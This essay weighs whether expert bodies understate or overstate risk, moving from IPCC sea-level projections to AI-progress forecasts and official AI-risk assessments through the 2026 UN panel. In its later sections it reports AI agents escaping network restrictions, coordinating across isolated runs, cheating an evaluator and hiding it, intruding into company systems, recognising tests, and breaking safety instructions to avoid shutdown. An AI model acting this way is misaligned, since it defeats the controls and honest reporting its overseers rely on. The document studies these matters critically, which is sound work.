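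The best case for the thesis is the IPCC's decision, in its 2007 report, not to estimate how much sea levels could rise if the glaciers draining the ice sheets sped up further. Ice sheets shrink when their surface melts, which scientists can calculate fairly well, and when their glaciers slide faster into the sea, which the models of the time reproduced badly. In the decade before the report, satellite and field measurements showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than in the models. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise the sea by 3–6 metres, though over centuries or millennia.

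According to Brysse and colleagues, the 2007 IPCC report could have handled the flow of ice in at least four ways. It could have used the models and warned readers about their flaws, presented several rough estimates side by side, called its figure a probable lower bound, or calculated the parts that were understood and assumed that ice flow would stay about the same. It took the last option and gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres for sea-level rise by the end of the century. It also warned that larger values were possible, and said that faster flow might add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the top of the range. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

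Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues complained in *Science* in 2007 that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus focused policymakers on the expected outcome and played down the extremes. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed the scientists involved, and in a 2012 article they traced the missing estimate partly to new observations that had discredited the old models, and partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and divided the work among them. The three also wrote the least-drama paper with Brysse, so the case study and that paper's thesis are not independent opinions.

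Several of the 2007 authors told the interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. That is believable, since much of the work on rough estimates had not yet passed peer review. But faster-flowing ice could only raise the total, so a range without it was bound to look too reassuring to anyone who skipped the warning. The IPCC's projections also left out carbon from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. If most poorly understood processes make things worse, an assessment that keeps leaving them out will tend to understate the danger, even if no author is thinking about reputation.

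Later IPCC reports handled ice loss better. In 2013 the IPCC included an estimate for rapid ice loss, and the likely range for sea-level rise under high emissions reached 0.98 metres by 2100. In 2021 it gave a similar likely range, but added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. Coastal planners could then prepare for the likely rise and also consider a much larger one. The later reports don't prove that the 2007 range was too low, because 2100 is still a long way off.

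### Reputation, habit and misses on the other side

Interviews give some direct evidence that reputation matters. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures in IPCC reports, which he attributed to the danger of crying wolf. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. If they are right, this is a clear case of respectability bias. But these are two people's impressions, and the 2007 authors who spoke about the ice estimate described their motives differently.

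Scientists had reason to fear raising a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused people at the agency of wanting to create a panic, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Yet NASA had only warned of a possibility, and the chemistry behind its warning was sound. In the unusually cold winter of 2010–11, Arctic ozone fell to the lowest level yet recorded there.

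Brysse and colleagues also cite the geologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. No industry was pressuring them, so a professional preference for gradual change better explains their reluctance. However, people remember this dispute because the dramatic theory won. Physicists were right to resist cold fusion, which was also a dramatic claim.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on a dislike of drama, is that forecasters tend to start from the accepted figure and adjust it too little. Brysse and colleagues object that this should produce errors in both directions. It should if the true value moves up and down at random, but if it keeps moving in one direction, forecasters who adjust too slowly will always be behind it.

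The IPCC has also erred towards alarm. Its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The claim came from a campaign group's report, which had relied on a magazine interview, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. The sea-level range appeared in a different volume, written by different authors. The mistake looks more like carelessness than a wish to frighten people, but it got through a review process that is supposed to filter out dramatic claims.

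Climate models have also overestimated warming. The IPCC's 2013 report compared 114 model runs with the warming measured between 1998 and 2012, and 111 of them showed more warming than was measured. This is much weaker evidence of a bias towards alarm than 111 independent errors would be, because all the runs were compared with the same fifteen years of real weather, in which natural variation slowed surface warming, and many shared the same assumptions about the Sun and volcanoes. Measured temperatures later rose back towards the projections.

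Some newer climate models warm by more than 5°C when carbon dioxide doubles. In 2021 the IPCC compared the models with past climates and recent measurements, and settled on a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The hottest models had reproduced observed warming poorly, so the lower range may not be another example of the timidity described by the least-drama thesis.

The thesis is also easy to misuse. A reader who believes that scientists always understate danger can adjust any assessment's estimate of danger upward, so that no assessment could count as evidence against the reader's fears. Checking each quantity separately is safer, and would justify a correction for sea level but little or none for temperature.

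### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasts are quicker to check, because many cover only a year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Most company leaders expected progress slightly too soon, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

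Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. The term first referred to the most accurate 2% of participants in a US government-sponsored tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but still underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

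The largest forecasting error concerned mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one in September. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Earlier studies found the same tendency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters at one company underestimated progress on benchmarks by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

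In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events related to threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions could be answered. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to AI achievements that later occurred.

| AI achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
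|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But they weren't independent, because better language models improved all of them. If the four always rose or fell together, the chance of all four would be the same as the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%. The superforecasters still missed badly, but their error was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

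Todd's explanation fits this. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Anyone who did the same would have made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, coding and revenue at once.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. Over all 38 questions, neither group's members typically beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Poor judgement about which trends will continue explains forecasts that were too high as well as those that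 were too low, while a reluctance to predict dramatic change would not explain the misses on carbon capture and hydrogen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panels also underestimated AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set may have had only 15 problems, in which case solving one more would raise a model's score by almost seven percentage points.

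Another measure is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a new result put it at 3.1 hours. By then, both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance, superforecasters by more.

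### Forecasters who expected a lot

People who already expected rapid progress did not all make the same mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts by 421 volunteers, mostly junior people in AI. Half expected machines that could do every human task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

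| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

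The volunteers predicted benchmark scores well, although those who answered late had a much better starting point. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The volunteers greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

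The bolder scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research and then far surpassing humans during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped create the scenario they were grading, and the figure of 70–90% that Todd gives also comes from their blog. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

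AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true, and that the other four had overestimated what AI would do and how soon. Those four included claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and would make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately collects the most widely publicized predictions, so its sample is weak evidence of what most experts believed. But it does explain how a newspaper reader could conclude that AI was overhyped while most experts were expecting too little.

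None of these groups was writing an official review. Academies and governments consult similar experts, so their reports may also be late, but lateness alone would not show that these institutions were protecting their reputations.

### Capability and catastrophe

All the successes and failures above concern what AI can do, how much it earns, or how people react to it. Forecasters have also estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but those estimates are almost impossible to score so far. Suppose that in 2022 one person put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and another put it at 0.1%, each spreading the risk evenly over the years. The first estimate implies about a 99.5% chance of no catastrophe in the first four years, and the second implies a chance of more than 99.99%. A reader who gave the two estimates equal weight in 2022 should, after four years without a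 catastrophe, give the first a weight of 49.9% and the second 50.1%.

To see whether short-term accuracy could help in judging long-term forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Because so few questions have been settled, a modest link could still emerge when more have answers in 2030.

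People who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its dangers, depending on why they thought the danger was small. The chance of a catastrophe from very capable AI is the chance that such AI arrives, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it does. Suppose one sceptic puts both at 10%, while another is certain that the AI will arrive but sees only a 1% chance that it ends badly. Both put the overall risk at 1%. If rapid progress persuades the first sceptic that the AI is definitely coming, that estimate should rise to 10%. The second sceptic already expected the AI to arrive and can stay at 1%.

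Fast progress can also change the second factor, but the direction is not obvious. It leaves less time to test safeguards, which should raise the estimate. It also gives researchers powerful systems to study sooner, and their findings could raise or lower it.

Some questions about AI risk go beyond test scores but stop short of catastrophe, and these can already be scored. The volunteers in the 2025 survey underestimated one measure of danger when they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". The company did raise it. Epoch AI thinks many of the volunteers underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training to create such a threat. But the rating describes what a person could do with a model's help, and a forecast of actual harm also has to estimate how many people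 would try and how often others would stop them.

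## What official assessments of AI risk have said since 2009

Nobody can yet check which estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe were right, but governments have still had to take advice on it, and that advice has changed a great deal. In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public about runaway machines. In 2026, a United Nations panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI were lacking.

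The 2009 panel had to judge an idea that dated from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines. Those machines would design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

### Three sceptical reports

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened the 2009 panel of AI researchers. The association is a scientific society, so its review was not strictly official, and neither was the American Physical Society's study of beam weapons. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits for genetic engineering in 1975. The members considered the long-term effects of AI on society, including whether people might lose control of AI.

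Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, published a short interim report that August. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control, but agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

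This was good advice, since in 2026 the United Nations' panel still counted making agents behave as intended among the unsolved problems. But Horvitz and Selman also contrasted the experts' judgement with "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", and reported a suggestion that researchers tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. They gave few reasons for thinking these outcomes unlikely. The panel wanted research into how likely the outcomes were, so it should have hesitated to assure the public that they were improbable. That assurance was reasonable for the machines of 2009, which could do very little without help, but the panel did not limit it to those machines.

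Horvitz later founded and helped to fund the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University. In September 2016, 17 experts led by the computer scientist Peter Stone published the study's first report. Their task was to describe how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, and they focused mostly on subjects such as transport, health care and jobs.

Although its subject was city life, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030" also assessed the danger to humankind. It found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat, and judged that machines with self-sustaining long-term goals were unlikely in the near future. It also said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". A study of city life in 2030 could not support the claim that such robots are probably impossible. Human brains show that matter can produce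 human intelligence, and no known law of nature prevents it from producing greater intelligence. The remark also responded more to fears from films than to those of researchers, who worried mainly about capable software with the wrong goal.

A month later the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of federal officials. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AI able to match a person across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

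The committee argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not fears about AI were justified. If so, officials could act without first settling that question. The committee wanted the government to deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and to pay for long-term research. It also wanted officials to watch for milestones in AI and report them.

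However, the argument holds only if the same action is enough whether superintelligent AI arrives early or late. Suppose reliable methods of control would take 15 years of intensive research. If superintelligent AI is 40 years away, a small research programme has time to grow. If it is 12 years away, the government needs a large programme immediately, and even that will finish three years too late. The committee's advice therefore depended on its estimate of timing much more than it acknowledged.

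| Claim | What it was about | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism about an intelligence explosion (2009) | Possibility and danger | None has happened, but AI now helps to build AI |
| AI is not an imminent threat to humankind (Stanford, 2016) | Timing of the danger | Correct for ten years |
| Machines with lasting goals are unlikely in the near future (Stanford, 2016) | Timing of an ability | Doubtful, since agents now plan and pursue goals through long tasks |
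| General AI is at least decades away (White House, 2016) | Timing of an ability | Not strictly refuted, but much too confident |
| Superintelligence should have little effect on policy (White House, 2016) | Policy | Sound only if the timing was right |

The reviewers did worst on timing. According to the United Nations' panel, AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. On one set of AI research tasks, agents did better than human researchers when the work took up to two hours but succeeded less often when it took eight. This is the first step in Good's argument, though not an intelligence explosion, and it came within 17 years of the Asilomar meeting.

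The claims about danger are harder to judge. People who feared superintelligence had in mind machines much more capable than any that existed in those years, so a decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the reviewers were right. The reviewers' mistakes about timing do not show that they were wrong about the danger either.

### How the Safety Report described disagreement

Official language changed quickly in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and two of the field's most respected researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly that AI might escape human control. In November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China met at Bletchley Park and declared that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

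New evidence and prestigious support arrived within months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to this change. AI had improved faster than most experts expected. But an official also risks less ridicule by repeating a warning from a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, than by repeating the same warning from a writer with no university post. The experiment with Vernon Smith's name suggests that the effect of prestige could be large.

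The Bletchley governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. The UK government published the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and Britain's AI Safety Institute hosted its secretariat. The report had to summarise research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to reduce the risks, without recommending policies. The 75 experts who contributed to the interim version included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN.

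The senior advisers disagreed strongly about AI risk. They included Stuart Russell, who had warned about loss of control for years; Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such warnings; and Edward Felten, who had helped to lead the White House's work in 2016. Their opinions ranged much more widely than those of Horvitz's panel or the Stanford experts.

The successive editions make it possible to follow one group's wording on loss of control over almost two years.

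| Edition | Risk from systems that existed then | Experts' views on whether it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Not significant, because the systems could not do enough | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but serious enough to consider |
| January 2025 | Still not capable enough, with modest progress in relevant abilities | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood and serious enough to warrant attention |
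| February 2026 | Early signs of relevant abilities, but not enough for loss of control | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because the harm could be so severe |

The judgement about existing systems changed as researchers collected evidence. An October 2025 update reported that AI models could increasingly recognise tests and might behave differently during them. This matters because developers usually have to test a model to find out whether it is safe. The 2026 edition added that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests.

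The description of experts' opinions changed much less. The move from "low" to "modest" likelihood between 2024 and 2025 may mean that some people had become more worried, or only that someone had edited the sentence. The assessments never said that experts had reached agreement. The 2024 assessment explained that the disagreement was hard to resolve because there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of loss of control. This was more candid than the 2006 nanotechnology committee's report, which gave the opinion of "most" scientists without any evidence of what they thought.

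Still, saying that experts disagree is not very informative. A minister who reads that some experts find loss of control implausible and others find it likely can't tell whether the two groups are equal in size or one has a single member. Surveys can estimate how many experts hold each view, but not which view is right.

The interim version also included an objection to its tone from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel, who thought the text was too negative and feared this would reduce its influence on policymakers. Readers could therefore see that at least one adviser considered the danger overstated. Most of the official reviews described so far include no such objection.

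### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 edition introduced the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because new abilities may appear before scientists have studied them.

Waiting is safe when a convincing warning will appear early enough to act on. If a parliament needs two years to pass a law and companies need another year to comply, the warning must come at least three years before the harm. The first harm from asbestos and tobacco came gradually and left people able to respond, but losing control of AI could take away people's ability to correct the mistake.

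Rapid progress makes the problem worse. The United Nations' panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If this continued, a parliament that spent two years on a law would end up regulating systems that could complete tasks about 11 to 64 times as long as when it began.

But fast progress is also a reason to be careful about acting early, because it can make a precaution obsolete. The UN panel points out that leading models now get almost perfect scores on many standard tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. A law that required safeguards above a certain score on such a test might soon cover every model, including harmless ones. It would then be expensive without giving regulators any useful information.

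The 2025 edition described two ways governments and companies were trying to reduce the dilemma. Some planned to introduce specific safeguards when evidence of a danger appeared, while others required developers to give evidence of safety before releasing a model. When nobody knows whether a model is safe, the first approach lets the developer continue and the second stops the release.

The phrase can therefore obscure a choice about who should bear the risk of not knowing. The UN panel's executive summary mentions only the danger of delay. A later chapter adds that governments acting now would do so with "insufficient scientific grounding", but the panel doesn't discuss what harm a mistaken precaution might do. It had some evidence of the benefits that could be lost, since it reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. A restriction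 on autonomous agents would probably not affect a narrow medical tool like that one, though a badly written law might.

### The United Nations panel

Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's 40 members serve for three years. According to the panel's *Panel Members*, they come from universities, companies, civil society and government, and their expertise ranges from core technical AI to ethics. Four of them work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

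The panel has to summarise existing research every year in a way that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it may write shorter briefs when something urgent happens. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's work. This leaves a large gap in its coverage of loss of control, since armed forces have strong reasons to build autonomous systems that are hard to stop.

Governments have less power over the panel's text than over reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries argued during the negotiations that governments should give some guidance on administration and have more say in choosing experts, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The General Assembly settled for a vague resolution that did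 not explain how the panel should set its rules. This gave the panel freedom and speed, but it had to begin work without agreed procedures for handling conflicts of interest or disagreement.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Introducing the report on 1 July 2026, the UN said its central warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel wrote that nobody could guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. In laboratories, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

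These are reasonable summaries of published experiments, but the panel supported its broader claims less well. It said the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. The paragraph with this claim cites no research, though the paragraphs after it do. The claim is plausible, since a system that can't act can't do much damage by itself, but it leaves open how large the risk was to begin with.

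The UN panel cited *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to support its statement that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped. The institute's researchers had tried to design an AI that would not resist being corrected or switched off, and had found the problem unsolved. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a self-taught researcher who had warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s and stood well outside the scientific mainstream. The panel cited his work as ordinary evidence, so it was not excluding outsiders. But a 2015 paper is poor evidence about methods in 2026, and the panel should have also cited newer work.

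The mandate also required the panel to document scientific disagreement, which it did well for jobs. It reported that employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect, and it gave economic forecasts that differed by a factor of ten. It gave no comparable range of opinion on loss of control, although the Safety Report had described one five months earlier and the two bodies share a chair. Loss of control is also missing from the panel's list of subjects on which science cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The panel said the list only gave examples, so the omission may mean little, but it could lead readers to think the science is more settled than it is.

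### The brief on the 2026 incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past restrictions on their network access. They also communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

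On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about this incident. The panel used both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by the research organisation METR, and earlier studies. Briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports, and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version while world leaders were meeting in New York.

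In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to. He said that all three had come together that summer in a real system rather than in a laboratory.

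The panel distinguished what had happened from what might happen later. The incident showed that agents could pursue unwanted goals, get around barriers and conceal what they had done. The panel then considered how the same mechanisms might operate in more capable agents, but did not estimate how likely severe loss of control was or when it might occur. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

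That refusal is sound. Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that present safeguards stop 99% of such incidents and a 50% chance that they stop only 70%. After people stop one incident, the first probability should rise to just 59%, because the weaker safeguards would usually have stopped it too. Even that small increase applies only to agents like those in the incident, not to agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them.

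The same caution should apply to alarming conclusions. One serious incident shows that something is possible, but nobody can calculate how common it is without knowing how many similar tests passed without trouble. The panel noted that the incident was not an isolated observation of unwanted goals. But it also wrote in the press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a much broader claim that is hard to reconcile with a brief in which the panel declined to estimate any probability.

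### Who was responsible?

Some critics think the UN panel's real mistake was to focus on the machines. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces how official definitions of AI dropped the reference to human-defined objectives. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". It removed the words "human-defined" in 2023, and in 2026 the UN panel defined AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives.

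Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere", because it seems to have no makers. The panel wrote, for example, that chatbots had "developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. Salvaggio replies that companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened the habit, and then released them. A legislator who reads only that chatbots flatter people may look for a technical fix without asking whether a company whose training rewarded flattery should pay for the harm.

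This is a good criticism of the panel's language, but Salvaggio overstates how much the panel ignored companies. Elsewhere in the preliminary report, the panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". It also called for liability rules that account for who controls an AI system.

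Salvaggio also argues that warnings about existential risk work as free advertising because they make the product sound powerful. Some companies may well benefit, but that doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. A drug company could boast about the strength of a medicine that is also dangerous.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a similar objection to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as an AI mystery that needed a technical solution, and had neglected established rules on companies' liability. In their view, OpenAI is responsible even though no human directed the agents, just as the owner of an escaped tiger is responsible without having told it where to go.

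The panel had acknowledged the security failure. It said the "immediate lesson" of the incident was that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked", though it did not say who had overlooked them. It was more concerned about how companies train agents.

Both explanations can be right, because an incident of this kind requires both an agent with an unwanted goal and a gap in the barriers. Suppose one run in a hundred produces an agent that tries to escape, and the barriers fail against one such agent in a thousand. A million runs would then lead to ten escapes. Making either the barrier failures or the unwanted goals ten times rarer would reduce this to one. Tucker and colleagues have a strong case for starting with the barriers, since companies already know how to improve them. But if more capable agents could defeat the barriers one time in a hundred, a million runs would lead to 100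 escapes. This possibility is the panel's best reason for worrying more about training.

### Too timid, or too close to power?

Others could reasonably complain that these assessments are too mild. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of the researchers behind *Corrigibility*, argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The Safety Report mentions human extinction as an outcome that some experts take seriously. The UN panel warned only of "catastrophic outcomes", and followed this mostly with examples of crimes that people might commit with AI's help. Someone convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares would think the panel was avoiding the subject.

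The least-drama thesis about climate scientists partly supports this complaint. Forty people from different regions and disciplines can agree more easily that methods of control are lacking than that humanity will probably die, and "broad consensus" may exclude the most alarming opinions. But it would equally exclude the view that loss of control is a fantasy, which the preliminary report also omits. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a much stronger claim than current evidence can establish, so a panel could decline to endorse it without being timid.

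Another group of critics worries about the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, observed that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or the conditions attached. The panel also published no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not hostile to the idea.

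They also noticed that the panel used evidence inconsistently. It warned that developers run many of the safety tests on their own products, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about what AI can do. The panel probably had little else to use in three months, since outsiders have limited access to the best models, but it could have marked which results came from companies with a commercial interest.

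In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel assesses. It is not obvious which way such ties would bias the panel's assessments. A donor with money in an AI company might prefer a reassuring assessment, but some people funded early AI work because they feared AI.

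Bengio's several roles raise a similar difficulty. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the British government gave notice in April 2025 that it would award Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Quebec, a £720,000 contract without competition. The government gave his position as chair of the Safety Report as a reason. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but asks who checks them in combination. The government maintains that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition. The contract does not contradict that claim, but readers have to take it on trust.

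Two days after the panel published its brief, its chair, Bengio, told the UN Security Council that governments should license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The panel may not prescribe policy. Bengio is entitled to his own opinion, but few people watching would have separated his recommendation from the panel's findings.

Critics also accuse the panel of accepting the industry's present structure. The panel suggested that coalitions of countries might pool money, data and computing power, possibly with help from a global fund. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. This is a fair point about economic power, but it has little to do with whether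 the panel judged loss of control correctly.

### The signs of bias, and their reverse

The five signs from the studies of boundary-work can help to compare the sceptical reports with the later ones.

| Sign | Reports of 2009 and 2016 | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a narrower question | Present at Stanford, which studied city life but judged the wider danger | Absent | Military AI excluded, by governments' choice |
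| One-sided membership | Likely in 2009 and at Stanford | Mostly absent | Unclear |
| Demanding an impossible demonstration | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tone stronger than the findings | Present, towards reassurance | Mostly absent | Present, towards alarm |
| Labels in place of arguments | Present | Absent | Absent |

The early reports show respectability bias in its usual form. Their reviewers compared a serious argument with science fiction and reassured readers more firmly than their analysis justified. They probably believed what they wrote, and they were right that the machines of the time were harmless. The White House committee did best of the three, because it published an argument that readers could check and asked officials to watch for signs that the argument was wrong.

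UN officials spoke more strongly about the panel's findings than the panel itself did. The panel called its work preliminary and listed many things it did not know. But in a UN press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, described the realities it had recorded as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel had summarised other people's research without independently verifying it. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). That is a political judgement about the evidence dilemma, and the panel's mandate did not allow it to make one.

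The panel's uneven treatment of disagreement is better evidence of a reversed bias, because it appears in the scientists' own text. They gave both sides of the dispute about jobs but only the worrying side of the dispute about control. One possible reason is that fear of AI has become respectable among the people who write such reports. Another is haste, since the panel had three months to finish and different members probably drafted different chapters. Bengio's influence alone doesn't explain the difference, because he also chaired the Safety Report, which describes the disagreement about control.

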